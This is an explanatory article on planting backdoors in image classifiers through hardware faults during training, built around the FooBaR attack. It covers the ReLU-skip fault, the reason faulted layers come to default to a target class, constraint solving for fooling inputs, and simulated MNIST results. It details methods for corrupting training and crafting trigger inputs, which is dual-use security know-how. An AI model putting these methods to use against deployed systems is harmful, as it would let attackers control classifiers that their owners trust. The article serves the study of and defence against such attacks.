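# Backdoors planted in neural networks by hardware faults during training

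## Background on training, backdoors and hardware faults

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with chosen inputs, while the network handles ordinary inputs normally. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training examples. They can also plant one without changing the examples, by forcing errors in the chip or memory used for training.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network that is learning to read handwritten digits without changing the training images or their labels. While the computer processes some or all of the images of the digit 8, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip so that part of the calculation comes out as zero. After training, the network reads digits about as well as it should, and the attacker never disturbs the hardware again. The attacker then reads out some of the network's internal numbers and uses them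 to compute an image that the network classifies as an 8, though it may look like a noisy icon of an aeroplane. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to propose an attack of this kind, which draws on two older fields, the study of how attackers corrupt machine learning and the study of how they break chips.

### How a network learns

An image classifier is a function that turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into one probability for each class. It does so in layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the outputs of layer *i* as

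a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} holds the outputs of the layer before, w_i the weights, b_i the biases, and φ is the activation function. The most common choice for φ is ReLU, defined as max(0, x): it passes a positive number on unchanged and outputs zero for everything else. A neuron with inputs 1.0 and 0.4, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2 computes 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, and ReLU passes on 0.3. If the second input rises to 0.9, the sum falls to −0.2 and ReLU outputs zero. In networks built for images, many layers are convolutional. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image, and the array of values that results is a feature map.

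The last layer produces one raw score per class, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence matters to an attacker because a wrong answer at 30% may arouse suspicion where one at 95% would not. *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later attack using faults during training, therefore counts successes above and below a confidence threshold separately.

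The weights and biases start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the forward pass, the computer runs a training image through all the layers and obtains a prediction. A loss function then measures how far the prediction lies from the correct label. Next comes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally the computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

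w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the computer works through the training images in batches and makes one update per batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training normally takes several.

The weight update depends on the values from the forward pass. If a fault forces some of those values to zero, the computer calculates the loss and the gradient from wrong numbers, and the resulting change to the weights remains after the fault ends. Faults that last only a few nanoseconds can therefore affect a model that people use for years, provided that enough of them push the weights in the same direction and later updates do not undo the effect.

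Few users train a large network from scratch. Many instead fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a new task and often replacing and retraining only the last few layers. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017, training an image network from scratch could take weeks on many graphics processors, while fine-tuning one could take a few hours on a single processor. After training or fine-tuning a model, users usually test it on images held back from training. The share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy, which a backdoor must not lower much, or the owner will reject the model.

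### Backdoors, poisoned data and adversarial examples

In the classic example of a backdoor, a sticker on a stop sign makes a detector classify it as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues started from a detector for American traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images. They copied training images, pasted a small picture onto each sign (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note) and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the detector on the original and altered images, producing three backdoored detectors, one for each picture. These classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and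 photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Altering training examples or their labels in this way is called data poisoning. The sticker is the trigger, a fixed pattern that activates the backdoor on many different inputs. The backdoor partly survived fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the backdoored detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the sticker was present. The sticker lowered the score of a comparison model that had never had a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

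A definition of backdoors based on this example excludes the attack in *FooBaR*. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data. The six attacker capabilities it lists include control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code, but not the ability to disturb the hardware during training. This is partly because NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

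Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave this name to images that an honestly trained network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. To find one, they took an image x and a wrong label l and searched for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l, while keeping all pixel values in their normal range. On handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while much stronger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs, and noted that networks give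 the wrong answers with high confidence.

An attacker with time to compute inputs may be able to fool a network that nobody has sabotaged. Gu and colleagues distinguish these adversarial examples, which exploit bugs in non-malicious models, from backdoors, which the attacker plants. The two are easy to tell apart when the trigger is a sticker, since a yellow square doesn't fool a detector without a backdoor. They are harder to tell apart when the backdoor comes from faults during training, because the attacker computes each fooling input individually, much like an adversarial example. One can check by running the same input through the benign model, the one that training without faults would have produced. If the benign model also outputs the attacker's target class, the faults contributed nothing. *FooBaR* therefore defines an attack as non-trivial only if the benign model outputs a different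 class from the target. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues add a stricter condition, called successful validation, which requires the benign model to give the altered image the same class it gave the original.

### Faults as a weapon

Security researchers first studied deliberate hardware errors in cryptography. In *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, the full version of a 1997 paper, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) showed that a single miscalculated digital signature can reveal a secret key. They attacked RSA, a signature scheme whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number N into two primes, p and q. To save time, many devices compute a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. If a fault corrupts only the half modulo p, the correct signature S and the faulty signature Ŝ agree modulo q but differ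 modulo p. Then q divides S − Ŝ but p does not, so the greatest common divisor of S − Ŝ and N is q.

For example, let N be 35, with p = 5 and q = 7, and let the correct signature be 17. A fault in the half of the computation done modulo 5 might change the signature to 24, which has the same remainder as 17 when divided by 7. The two signatures differ by 7, which is the secret factor q.

Boneh and colleagues stressed that their attacks were theoretical and that they knew of no published experiment. In later experiments, attackers learned to disrupt a chip with a brief dip in its supply voltage, an irregular clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, and to make a smartcard skip the comparison that checks a PIN. Resistance to physical attack has since become part of smartcard certification, as Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) note in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded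 Neural Network Models*.

Two kinds of fault matter most for neural networks. One is the instruction skip, which makes a processor pass over a single instruction and carry on with the next. Its effect depends on which instruction is skipped, and ReLU contains one that is very useful to an attacker. A typical program for ReLU compares the input with zero. If the input is positive, the program copies it to the output and then jumps over the lines that would set the output to zero. If the jump is skipped, the processor runs those lines and overwrites the value it has just stored, so the neuron outputs zero whatever its input. This is called the ReLU-skip fault, and it changes nothing for negative inputs, since their output is already zero.

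The other kind of fault is a flipped bit in memory, where a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Attackers can flip bits with a laser, or by software alone with Rowhammer, which rapidly and repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory. The damage depends on which bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which a computer stores in 32 bits as 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of the bits that hold the factor 1.25 may yield 0.15625828, a negligible change for any network. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent yields 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every input until something overwrites it, whereas a skipped instruction spoils only one execution.

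### Attacks on finished models, 2017 to 2021

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, applied the idea to neural networks, but only in simulation. One of their two attacks changes a single bias enough to decide the classification. In a hidden layer this works with ReLU, which passes on a huge positive value at full size. The other attack uses gradients to find which weights most affect the probability of a chosen class, then tries to reduce the number it has to alter. According to Dumont and colleagues, it still needed hundreds of faults for a standard image network of the time.

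A year later, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, produced such faults physically by aiming a laser at a small microcontroller while it computed activation functions. The ReLU-skip fault comes from this work. In two older activation functions, skipping an instruction reversed a sign instead, so a sigmoid output y became 1 − y and a tanh output y became −y. The laser experiments covered single neurons in a tiny network with random weights, and the researchers used simulation for whole digit classifiers. In those simulations, they had to fault at least three quarters of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer during a single classification to misclassify more than half of the inputs, and they could not choose which wrong answer the network gave.

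Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and found that most of the models had at least one parameter where a single flip destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that 40% to 50% of all parameters could cause a loss of more than 10% when one of their bits was flipped. Much of this fragility comes from the exponent bits of the 32-bit format. Storing the weights of small digit classifiers at low precision cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to between 1% and 2%. Low-precision models can still fail after a few chosen flips, however. Dumont and colleagues report that a search by Rakin and colleagues found 13 bits, among the 93 million in a low-precision model, that reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% when flipped.

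An attack that makes a model fail on everything is easy to notice, so other researchers looked for subtler damage. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) used optimisation to find the smallest weight changes that would make a model assign a few selected images to chosen wrong classes while keeping its labels for other images. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.86 for the method of Liu and colleagues. But the attack works only for a fixed list of at most about ten images. Rakin and colleagues came closest to a true backdoor by flipping bits in stored weights that contribute to a target class and generating a trigger to match.

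All of these attacks target a model that has already been trained. If an attack changes stored weights, the owner can detect the changes by regularly comparing the weights in memory with a protected copy, and can then restore the original. Breier and colleagues point this out in *FooBaR* for the trigger attack. If faults during training planted the backdoor, the protected copy would contain it too. In attacks that disturb the computation directly, the attacker must inject faults each time they want the model to give a wrong answer.

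*FooBaR* therefore asked whether faults injected during training could bias a network so that an attacker could exploit it after deployment without injecting more. If so, the danger would depend on whether the model keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs, whether the attacker can generate enough different fooling inputs to defeat a blacklist, and how few faults are enough. In this scenario, the attacker can see the training images as they are processed and time the faults to match, but cannot alter the data. After training, the attacker must also be able to recover the weights and biases that feed the faulted neurons.

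## The mathematics of a faulted layer and the inputs that exploit it

The attacker in *FooBaR* injects ReLU-skip faults while the network processes particular training images, and after training must recover the weights and biases of the faulted neurons. Breier and colleagues suggest using side-channel analysis, which infers a chip's internal values from physical traces such as its electromagnetic emissions.

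The attacker needs only part of the model and no training images at this stage. In a classifier for digits of 28 × 28 pixels, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights and one bias, so an attacker who faulted 25 such neurons must recover 19,625 parameters. The whole network in the main experiment, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, has about 111,000 parameters.

Write M for the benign model and M′ for the infected model, the one that results from training with faults. An attack with target class c and fooling input x′ is non-trivial if

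M′(x′) = c and M(x′) ≠ c.

The attacker also wants M′ to be about as accurate as M, both overall and for each class. Per-class accuracy matters because all the faults fall on a single class. If M′ misclassified an extra tenth of the 8s, its overall accuracy would drop by only about one percentage point, and an owner who checked only that figure might miss the problem.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a target class, a hidden layer and a set of ReLUs in that layer. During training, the attacker forces those ReLUs to zero for a fraction χ of the target-class images (the notation is from Martínez-Mejía and colleagues) and does not fault images of other classes. The fraction must be below 1. If the target class were the digit 8 and the attacker faulted every 8, the later layers would never receive the activations that an ordinary 8 produces, and the finished model would fail on 8s.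 Breier and colleagues set χ to one half because they had observed that this left accuracy almost intact, and they did not test whether a smaller fraction would be enough.

The attacker's choice of neurons doesn't matter in a fully connected layer, because every neuron receives every input and the neurons are interchangeable before training. The simulations therefore faulted the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. In a convolutional layer the choice matters, because each ReLU belongs to a particular filter and a particular place in the image.

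### Why the network ties silence to the target class

Breier and colleagues present the next step as an intuition. If a layer output zeros while the network was learning the target class, an input that makes the layer output zeros again should come out as that class. The reason lies in backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient by working backwards from the output layer. In the notation of Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of an online textbook, the gradients for a weight w and a bias b are

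∂C/∂w = a_in · δ_out and ∂C/∂b = δ_out.

Here C is the loss, a_in is the activation the weight multiplies, and δ_out is the error of the neuron the weight feeds into, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with that neuron's sum. A weight therefore changes slowly when the activation it multiplies is small. After a ReLU-skip fault the activation is zero, so that image doesn't change the weight. The bias still changes, because its gradient doesn't contain a_in.

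Suppose the attacker sets all of a layer's outputs to zero. The next layer's sums then consist of its biases alone, and its weights get no gradient. Its biases still get a gradient, as do the weights in later layers, as long as some neurons in between output a positive number from their biases. Every faulted 8, however it was drawn, reaches the later layers as the same row of zeros. Training can lower the loss on these images only by changing the later parameters so that a row of zeros produces the answer 8.

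A small calculation, which is an illustration and comes from none of the papers, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take ten classes, a faulted layer that feeds softmax directly, biases of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. All ten scores are zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.100. For softmax, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's bias is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes, derives this with the sign reversed, because it maximises the log-probability instead of minimising the loss.) The gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the target class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. One update raises the target's bias to 0.09 and lowers the others to −0.01. The next faulted image then gives the target class a probability of

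e^0.09 / (e^0.09 + 9e^−0.01) ≈ 1.094 / 10.005 ≈ 0.109.

If nothing else moved the biases, the probability would reach 0.22 after ten such updates and pass one half at the 28th.

In real training, other images also move the biases. At the start, an unfaulted 8 raises the target's bias by the same 0.09, and an image of any other digit lowers it by 0.01. The nine other digits are each as common as 8, so these changes cancel out. The faults make a difference only after the network has learned to read ordinary images, when the errors on those images are close to zero and the images hardly move the biases. A faulted 8 still produces a large error, because no weight leading out of the zeroed layer can learn from it. It therefore keeps raising the target's bias until the network answers 8 whenever that layer outputs all zeros.

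One might expect the raised bias to drag ordinary images towards the target class as well. For those images, however, the weights can compensate. When the computer makes one update on an image with activations h_j, the score of class k for that same image changes by

−η (p_k − y_k)(1 + Σ h_j²),

where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k the label. The 1 is the contribution of the bias and the sum is the contribution of the weights. If ten neurons each output 1, the weights supply ten elevenths of any correction and the bias only one eleventh. Ordinary images of a 3 or a 7 thus correct the network mainly through weights that a silent layer never uses, and most of the target's advantage in the bias survives. The target class becomes the default answer, which activity in the layer overrides.

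The backdoor depends more on the labels of the images that silence the layer than on the zeros themselves. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons throughout training and plants no backdoor, because the zeros fall on all classes alike. For a set of images that all silence the layer, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the mix of labels in the set. If all ten digits silenced the layer equally often, the best prediction would be 10% for each. In the attack only 8s silence it, so the best prediction is 100% for 8.

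The derivation leaves open what happens in the layers before the fault. There, backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the activation function, which for ReLU is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. A faulted ReLU may have a positive input and an output of zero, so its slope depends on which of the two the program uses to compute it. If the program uses the stored output, it gets 0 and leaves the faulted neuron's own weights unchanged, but if it uses the stored input, it gets 1 and updates those weights as though the neuron had worked. Breier and colleagues programmed the backward pass under faults from scratch but do not specify in the paper which slope a faulted ReLU receives. The choice doesn't affect the argument above, because this slope does not appear in the gradients of any parameter after the faulted layer. It could affect how much the earlier layers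 learn from faulted images, and perhaps how well the infected model keeps its accuracy.

### Faulting only some of the neurons

An attacker would rather fault a few neurons than a whole layer, but the association is then weaker. On a faulted 8, the unfaulted neurons still output what they normally do for an 8. Their outgoing weights still learn, so the network can reduce its error by relying more on these neurons, which leaves less error to push up the bias.

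The rest of the network now receives zeros from the faulted neurons and the usual activity for an 8 from the others, instead of zeros from every neuron. An attacker who later builds an input from a picture of an aeroplane can reproduce the zeros, but the other neurons will respond to the aeroplane, and their activity may not match that for an 8.

Some association still forms. Images of other digits lower the weight from a faulted neuron to the score for 8 whenever they activate the neuron. Only unfaulted 8s raise it, and with χ at one half, the attacker faults half of the 8s. Activity in the neuron therefore tends to count against the target class more than it would in the benign model, and inactivity counts in its favour. In the simulations, faulting about 25 of 128 neurons was enough for high success rates.

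### Turning the backdoor into inequalities

To use the backdoor, the attacker has to make the zeros reappear. One way is to fault the device again while it classifies an image. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, do this on a small ARM microcontroller. They characterise exactly how a fault changes the data inside the network, train a model to react to the pattern the fault leaves in a feature map, and later produce that pattern with an electromagnetic pulse. Unlike *FooBaR*, this attack injects the fault during use rather than training, so the attacker needs access to the device every time. Someone must also have planted the backdoor beforehand, for example through a compromised supplier.

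Breier and colleagues consider faults at the time of use too much to ask of an attacker, and compute an input that produces the zeros by itself. If x is the list of pixel values, and w_j and b_j are the weights and bias of faulted neuron j, the input has to satisfy

x · w_j + b_j ≤ 0 for every faulted neuron j,

where x · w_j means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. An inequality is enough because ReLU outputs zero for every sum that isn't positive. This leaves the attacker a lot of room. With a sigmoid, whose output rises smoothly with its input, the attacker would have to hit one particular sum to reproduce one particular faulted output, and far fewer images would qualify.

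A completely black image is an easy approximate solution to the constraints, whatever the weights are. When every pixel is zero, each neuron's sum equals its bias, so the neuron outputs zero if the bias is negative and a value close to zero if the bias is small and positive. But a defender can simply block a single image, so the attacker wants many inputs, preferably ones that look like pictures of something.

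Breier and colleagues therefore start from a base pattern, the image from which they build the fooling input, and allow each pixel to move by at most a distance d. If the base pattern has the value q_i at pixel i, the fooling input must satisfy

max(q_i − d, 0) ≤ x_i ≤ min(q_i + d, 1).

A value of d = 0.7, found by trial, gave images that still resembled the base pattern and left the constraints solvable. This is a large allowance, since pixel values range from 0 to 1. A white pixel may darken to 0.3 and a black one may brighten to 0.7, so the limit alone does not guarantee that the white parts stay brighter than the black ones. The resemblance depends on the solver not having to use the full allowance.

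For each base pattern, the program first lists the permitted range of every pixel. For each faulted neuron, it then uses the neuron's weights and bias to add the condition that its ReLU must output zero. It passes these conditions to a linear constraint solver, a library in the mathematics package SageMath, which either returns an image that meets them all or reports that none exists. To get several images from one base pattern, Breier and colleagues also set the total brightness to different values. A handwritten digit can serve as the base pattern, but they used icons in most tests because a digit already resembles some targets more than others. For example, a 1 is closer to a 7 than to an 8.

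If the attacker faulted the whole layer, a solution recreates the faulted state exactly. The later layers receive the same zeros they received from a faulted 8 during training, so they produce the same probabilities whether the picture is an aeroplane, a 4 or noise. For a given infected model, then, either every solution works or none does.

A benign model also has a default class. Breier and colleagues built twelve images to silence all 128 neurons in the first hidden layer of a benign model, and the model put all twelve into one class. So putting such images into a single class isn't by itself a sign that a model was attacked. The faults let the attacker choose the class, and they make the model much more confident in it.

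### An example with two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and suppose the attacker has faulted two neurons. The first has weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.2. The second has weights (−1, 1) and a bias of −0.1. The fooling input must satisfy

2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 ≤ 0 and −x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 ≤ 0.

Let the base pattern be (0.9, 0.3). The first sum is then 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the first neuron is active, and the second sum is −0.7, so the second neuron is already silent. With d = 0.7, x₁ can range from 0.2 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The point (0.3, 0.4) is a solution, since 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 and −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0. The black image (0, 0) would also silence both neurons, but the limit on x₁ excludes it.

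With d = 0.5 there is no solution. Adding the two inequalities eliminates x₂ and leaves x₁ ≤ 0.3, but the base pattern now requires x₁ ≥ 0.4. The smallest distance that works is 0.6, where (0.3, 0.4) is the only solution.

The point (0.3, 0.4) lies on the boundary of both constraints. If further training raised either bias by 0.05, its neuron would output 0.05 instead of zero. A fooling input is computed for one particular set of weights, and Breier and colleagues acknowledge that if the victim retrains the network without faults, the attacker can no longer force the zeros.

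### Why constraints conflict

In the example, faulting the second neuron as well as the first raises the smallest workable distance from about 0.43 to 0.6, even though the second neuron is silent at the base pattern. If the attacker had faulted only the first neuron, d = 0.5 would have been enough, because the point (0.4, 0.7) gives that neuron a sum of 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.1. But the same point gives the second neuron a sum of 0.2, which activates it. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ silences the first neuron, and raising x₂ also activates the second.

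A third neuron can rule out every solution. If its weights are (−1, −1) and its bias is 0.8, it is silent only when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8. The first two neurons limit x₁ to at most 0.3 and x₂ to at most 0.4, so the sum cannot exceed 0.7, and no solution exists for any value of d. The black image also fails, because the third neuron outputs 0.8 when both pixels are zero.

Each faulted neuron adds one inequality, which can only shrink the set of solutions, and reducing d shrinks it further. Faulting more neurons strengthens the association during training but makes fooling inputs harder to find, so the attacker has to balance the two. A 784-pixel image leaves much more room for solutions than a two-pixel image, and in the fully connected network the solver failed in only 34 of 1,200 cases.

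Convolutional layers are tighter. A filter F computes one sum for each small patch M of the image, so silencing it requires

M · F + b ≤ 0 for every patch M,

with the same condition for every other faulted filter. The convolutional network in *FooBaR* has five filters of 3 × 3 weights, which move across the image two pixels at a time. Each filter covers 14 × 14 = 196 patches, which makes 980 ReLUs in all. To silence one filter the attacker must recover only ten numbers, nine weights and a bias, but these ten numbers generate 196 inequalities. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a single pixel can appear in up to four of them.

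Filters can also impose opposing constraints. Suppose one filter responds where the image gets brighter from left to right, and another has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it responds where the image gets darker. If both biases are zero, silencing the first requires M · F ≤ 0 and silencing the second requires M · F ≥ 0, so M · F must be zero in every patch. No icon with a sharp vertical edge meets this condition. Real filters are rarely exact opposites, but Breier and colleagues still ran into conflicts. Their solver found images for one or two faulted filters but none for three or more. A black image silences any filter whose bias is not positive, so the failures must come from filters with positive biases or from the additional constraints on pixel values and brightness.

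### Deeper layers

All of this assumes that the faulted neurons take their sums directly from the pixels. A neuron in the second hidden layer takes its sum from the outputs of the first, and each of those has already passed through a ReLU. If V holds the second neuron's weights, c is its bias, and W and b are the weights and biases of the first layer, the constraint becomes

V · max(0, Wx + b) + c ≤ 0.

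This is no longer linear in x, and the solutions can fall into separate pieces. Take a single pixel x and two neurons in the first layer, one computing max(0, x − 0.5) and the other max(0, 0.5 − x). Let the neuron in the second layer have weights of −1 for both and a bias of 0.2. The two outputs add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so the neuron is silent only if that distance is at least 0.2. Pixel values up to 0.3 and from 0.7 upwards satisfy this, but values in between don't. This separation can't happen with linear constraints, because every point on the line between two solutions is also a solution, and linear solvers rely on that.

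The constraints are still piecewise linear, because a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and acts as a linear function within each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys the mathematics of such networks. If the attacker fixes in advance which neurons of the first layer are active, the problem becomes linear again. But 128 neurons allow up to 2^128 combinations, and every further layer multiplies the number. A solver can treat each neuron's state as a yes-or-no variable and search the combinations without trying them all, though the search can still take impractically long.

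Breier and colleagues faulted deeper layers in some of their simulations and found that the models stayed accurate on ordinary images, but they did not try to compute fooling inputs for those models. According to Martínez-Mejía and colleagues, constraint solving works only for simple networks with faults in shallow layers. They instead used gradient descent on the image to search for an input that brings the faulted ReLUs close to zero. This method does not require linear constraints.

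## Simulated instruction skips in small digit classifiers

Breier and colleagues tested the attack only in software. Their training program sets the outputs of chosen ReLUs to zero while it processes chosen images, and they describe both experiments as simulations in their released code. A simulated fault always hits the intended ReLU during the intended image and disturbs nothing else on the chip. The results therefore show how the faults would affect a network if an attacker could produce them flawlessly.

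### The fully connected network

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The faults struck the first hidden layer, which has 128 neurons, while the network processed a random half of the target-class images. Breier and colleagues trained 100 infected models, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten fault levels, which ranged from 10% of the layer's neurons to all of them.

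For each model, they tried to compute 12 fooling inputs by constraint solving. Ten used icons as base patterns, with five icons picked at random from an open-source set and two images of different total brightness for each icon. The other two had no base pattern. The attack success rate is the share of the resulting images that the infected model assigned to the target class.

With 25 or more neurons faulted, Breier and colleagues report success rates from 60% to 100%, and the models gave their wrong answers with high confidence. The paper's text equates 25 neurons with 10% of the 128-neuron layer, but 25 is about 20%, and 10% is about 12 neurons. The caption under the sample images has the correct numbers. Fewer neurons can sometimes be enough. In one example with 10% of the ReLUs faulted, the solver started from a handwritten 4 and produced an image that the infected model classified as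 a 7 with more than 90% confidence.

With only 12 images, each one moves the success rate by about eight percentage points. If an attack works on 8 of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 90%. The images also come in pairs built from the same icon, so they are not fully independent. When the attacker has faulted the whole layer, the images either all work or all fail, so they amount to a single test. The results across the ten target classes and ten fault levels are much stronger evidence than the success rate of any one model.

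The solver failed to find an image in 34 of the 1,200 cases. All of these failures were among the 120 cases in which all 128 neurons were faulted, so more than a quarter of those cases had no solution. The success rate counts only the images that the solver produced, so these failures do not lower it. An attacker who faults the whole layer could therefore have a success rate of 100% and still be unable to use some of the pictures they wanted. According to Breier and colleagues, a laptop can compute a model's 12 images in under an hour.

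### What the fooling inputs look like

The sample images for target class 3 become noisier as the number of faulted neurons rises from 12 to 128, because the solver changes more pixels to meet the extra constraints. The icons remain recognisable despite the generous limit of d = 0.7. The two images without a base pattern look like noise from the start.

A person checking the inputs would notice the attack, because a noisy icon is plainly not a digit, so it suits systems that classify images without anyone looking at them. "Misclassify" also has a looser meaning here than it did for the stop sign with a sticker. An icon of an aeroplane has no correct label among the ten digits, so every answer is wrong and the attacker only chooses which one the classifier gives.

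Breier and colleagues still used icons, because a digit would have been easier to misclassify as any target it resembled. The measured success rates therefore apply to images that are not digits. The evidence that one digit can be made to pass as another is mainly the 4 that was classified as a 7.

### Accuracy on ordinary digits

The benign model classified about 97.3% of the test digits correctly, and the 100 infected models scored between 96.9% and 98%. Some infected models did better than the benign one, which suggests that much of the spread comes from ordinary variation between training runs. The lowest-scoring model made about 40 more errors than the benign one on the 10,000 test images. If all 40 were on images of the target digit, accuracy on that digit would fall by about four points. Breier and colleagues state that the accuracy for each class was also indistinguishable from the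 benign model's.

The faulted neurons keep working normally for other images, which helps explain why the network loses so little accuracy. A ReLU can also stop activating permanently during training if its weights change so that its input is always negative, a failure known as a dying ReLU. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes a way to exploit this without hardware faults, by reordering the training examples so that the inputs to a chosen ReLU layer tend to become negative. Rearranging 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images lowered the accuracy of a fully connected network from 95.93% to 95.04% after five epochs. This attack is meant to impair learning in general and plants no backdoor. In the simulations by Breier and colleagues, the neurons output zero only temporarily and only for one class, so the network can learn to associate the zero outputs with that class while still using the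 neurons for everything else.

### The convolutional network

The second experiment used the small convolutional network with five filters. Each filter accounts for a fifth of the ReLUs, so the fault levels were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Breier and colleagues trained one model per level, with the digit 8 as the only target class. They chose 8 because its success rates in the fully connected network had been about average.

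| ReLUs faulted | Attack success rate | Mean confidence of successful attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 97% |
| 20% (one filter) | 66% (8 of 12) | 95% | 97% |
| 40% (two filters) | 100% (12 of 12) | 97% | 97% |
| 60% (three filters) | No solution | – | 96% |
| 80% (four filters) | No solution | – | 97% |
| 100% (five filters) | No solution | – | 95% |

The rise from 8 to 12 successes fits the idea that more faulted ReLUs create a stronger association, but it comes from only two models and 24 images. Even if the images were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eleven when both models were equally vulnerable.

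With three or more filters, the program found no solution to the attacker's constraints. Solving took 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, less than in the fully connected network, probably because each constraint involves only the nine pixels under a filter instead of all 784. Breier and colleagues always faulted the filters in their stored order, and they note that another combination of ReLUs might produce constraints that are easier to solve.

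They call the accuracy of all five models indistinguishable from that of the benign one. This is fair for the two models an attacker could use, but the model with all its ReLUs faulted lost two percentage points, or about 200 test images. Since the test set contains roughly 1,000 images of each digit, that entire loss could come from misclassifying a fifth of the 8s.

### The comparison with benign models

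To see how benign models classify this kind of image, Breier and colleagues treated a certain number of neurons in them as if an attacker had faulted them, and computed 12 images that silenced those neurons. They then recorded the class the models predicted most often and the "mean confidence" for it.

| Neurons silenced | Images in the most frequent class | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.092 |
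| 25 | 6 of 12 | 0.035 |
| 38 | 4 of 12 | 0.057 |
| 51 | 6 of 12 | 0.074 |
| 64 | 6 of 12 | 0.023 |
| 76 | 6 of 12 | 0.075 |
| 89 | 8 of 12 | 0.073 |
| 102 | 6 of 12 | 0.059 |
| 115 | 4 of 12 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 12 of 12 | 0.092 |

The confidence figures cannot be the probabilities of the classes the models chose. The chosen class has the highest of ten probabilities that add up to 1, so its probability must be at least 0.1. Nine of the ten confidence figures are below 0.1.

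Some values in the column are too low even if Breier and colleagues averaged the probability of the most frequent class over all 12 images, including those that the model put in other classes. With 25 neurons silenced, six images fell into the most frequent class, each with a probability of at least 0.1. Those six alone would bring the average over 12 images to at least 0.05, but the table lists 0.035. The figures for 64 and 128 neurons are impossible for the same reason. The column must measure something else or contain an error.

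This weakens Breier and colleagues' conclusion that benign models give such images very low confidence, while infected models give them high confidence. The conclusion may well be true when the whole layer is silent. The later layers of a benign model then receive only zeros, so if their biases are small, every class gets a probability near 0.1. It is less obvious when only 12 neurons are silent and the other 116 respond to a picture unlike anything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ordinary ReLU networks almost always give confident answers to inputs far from their training data. Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit how far away an icon can be, so the result doesn't prove that a benign model would be confident here, but it is a reason not to assume low confidence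 without a usable measurement.

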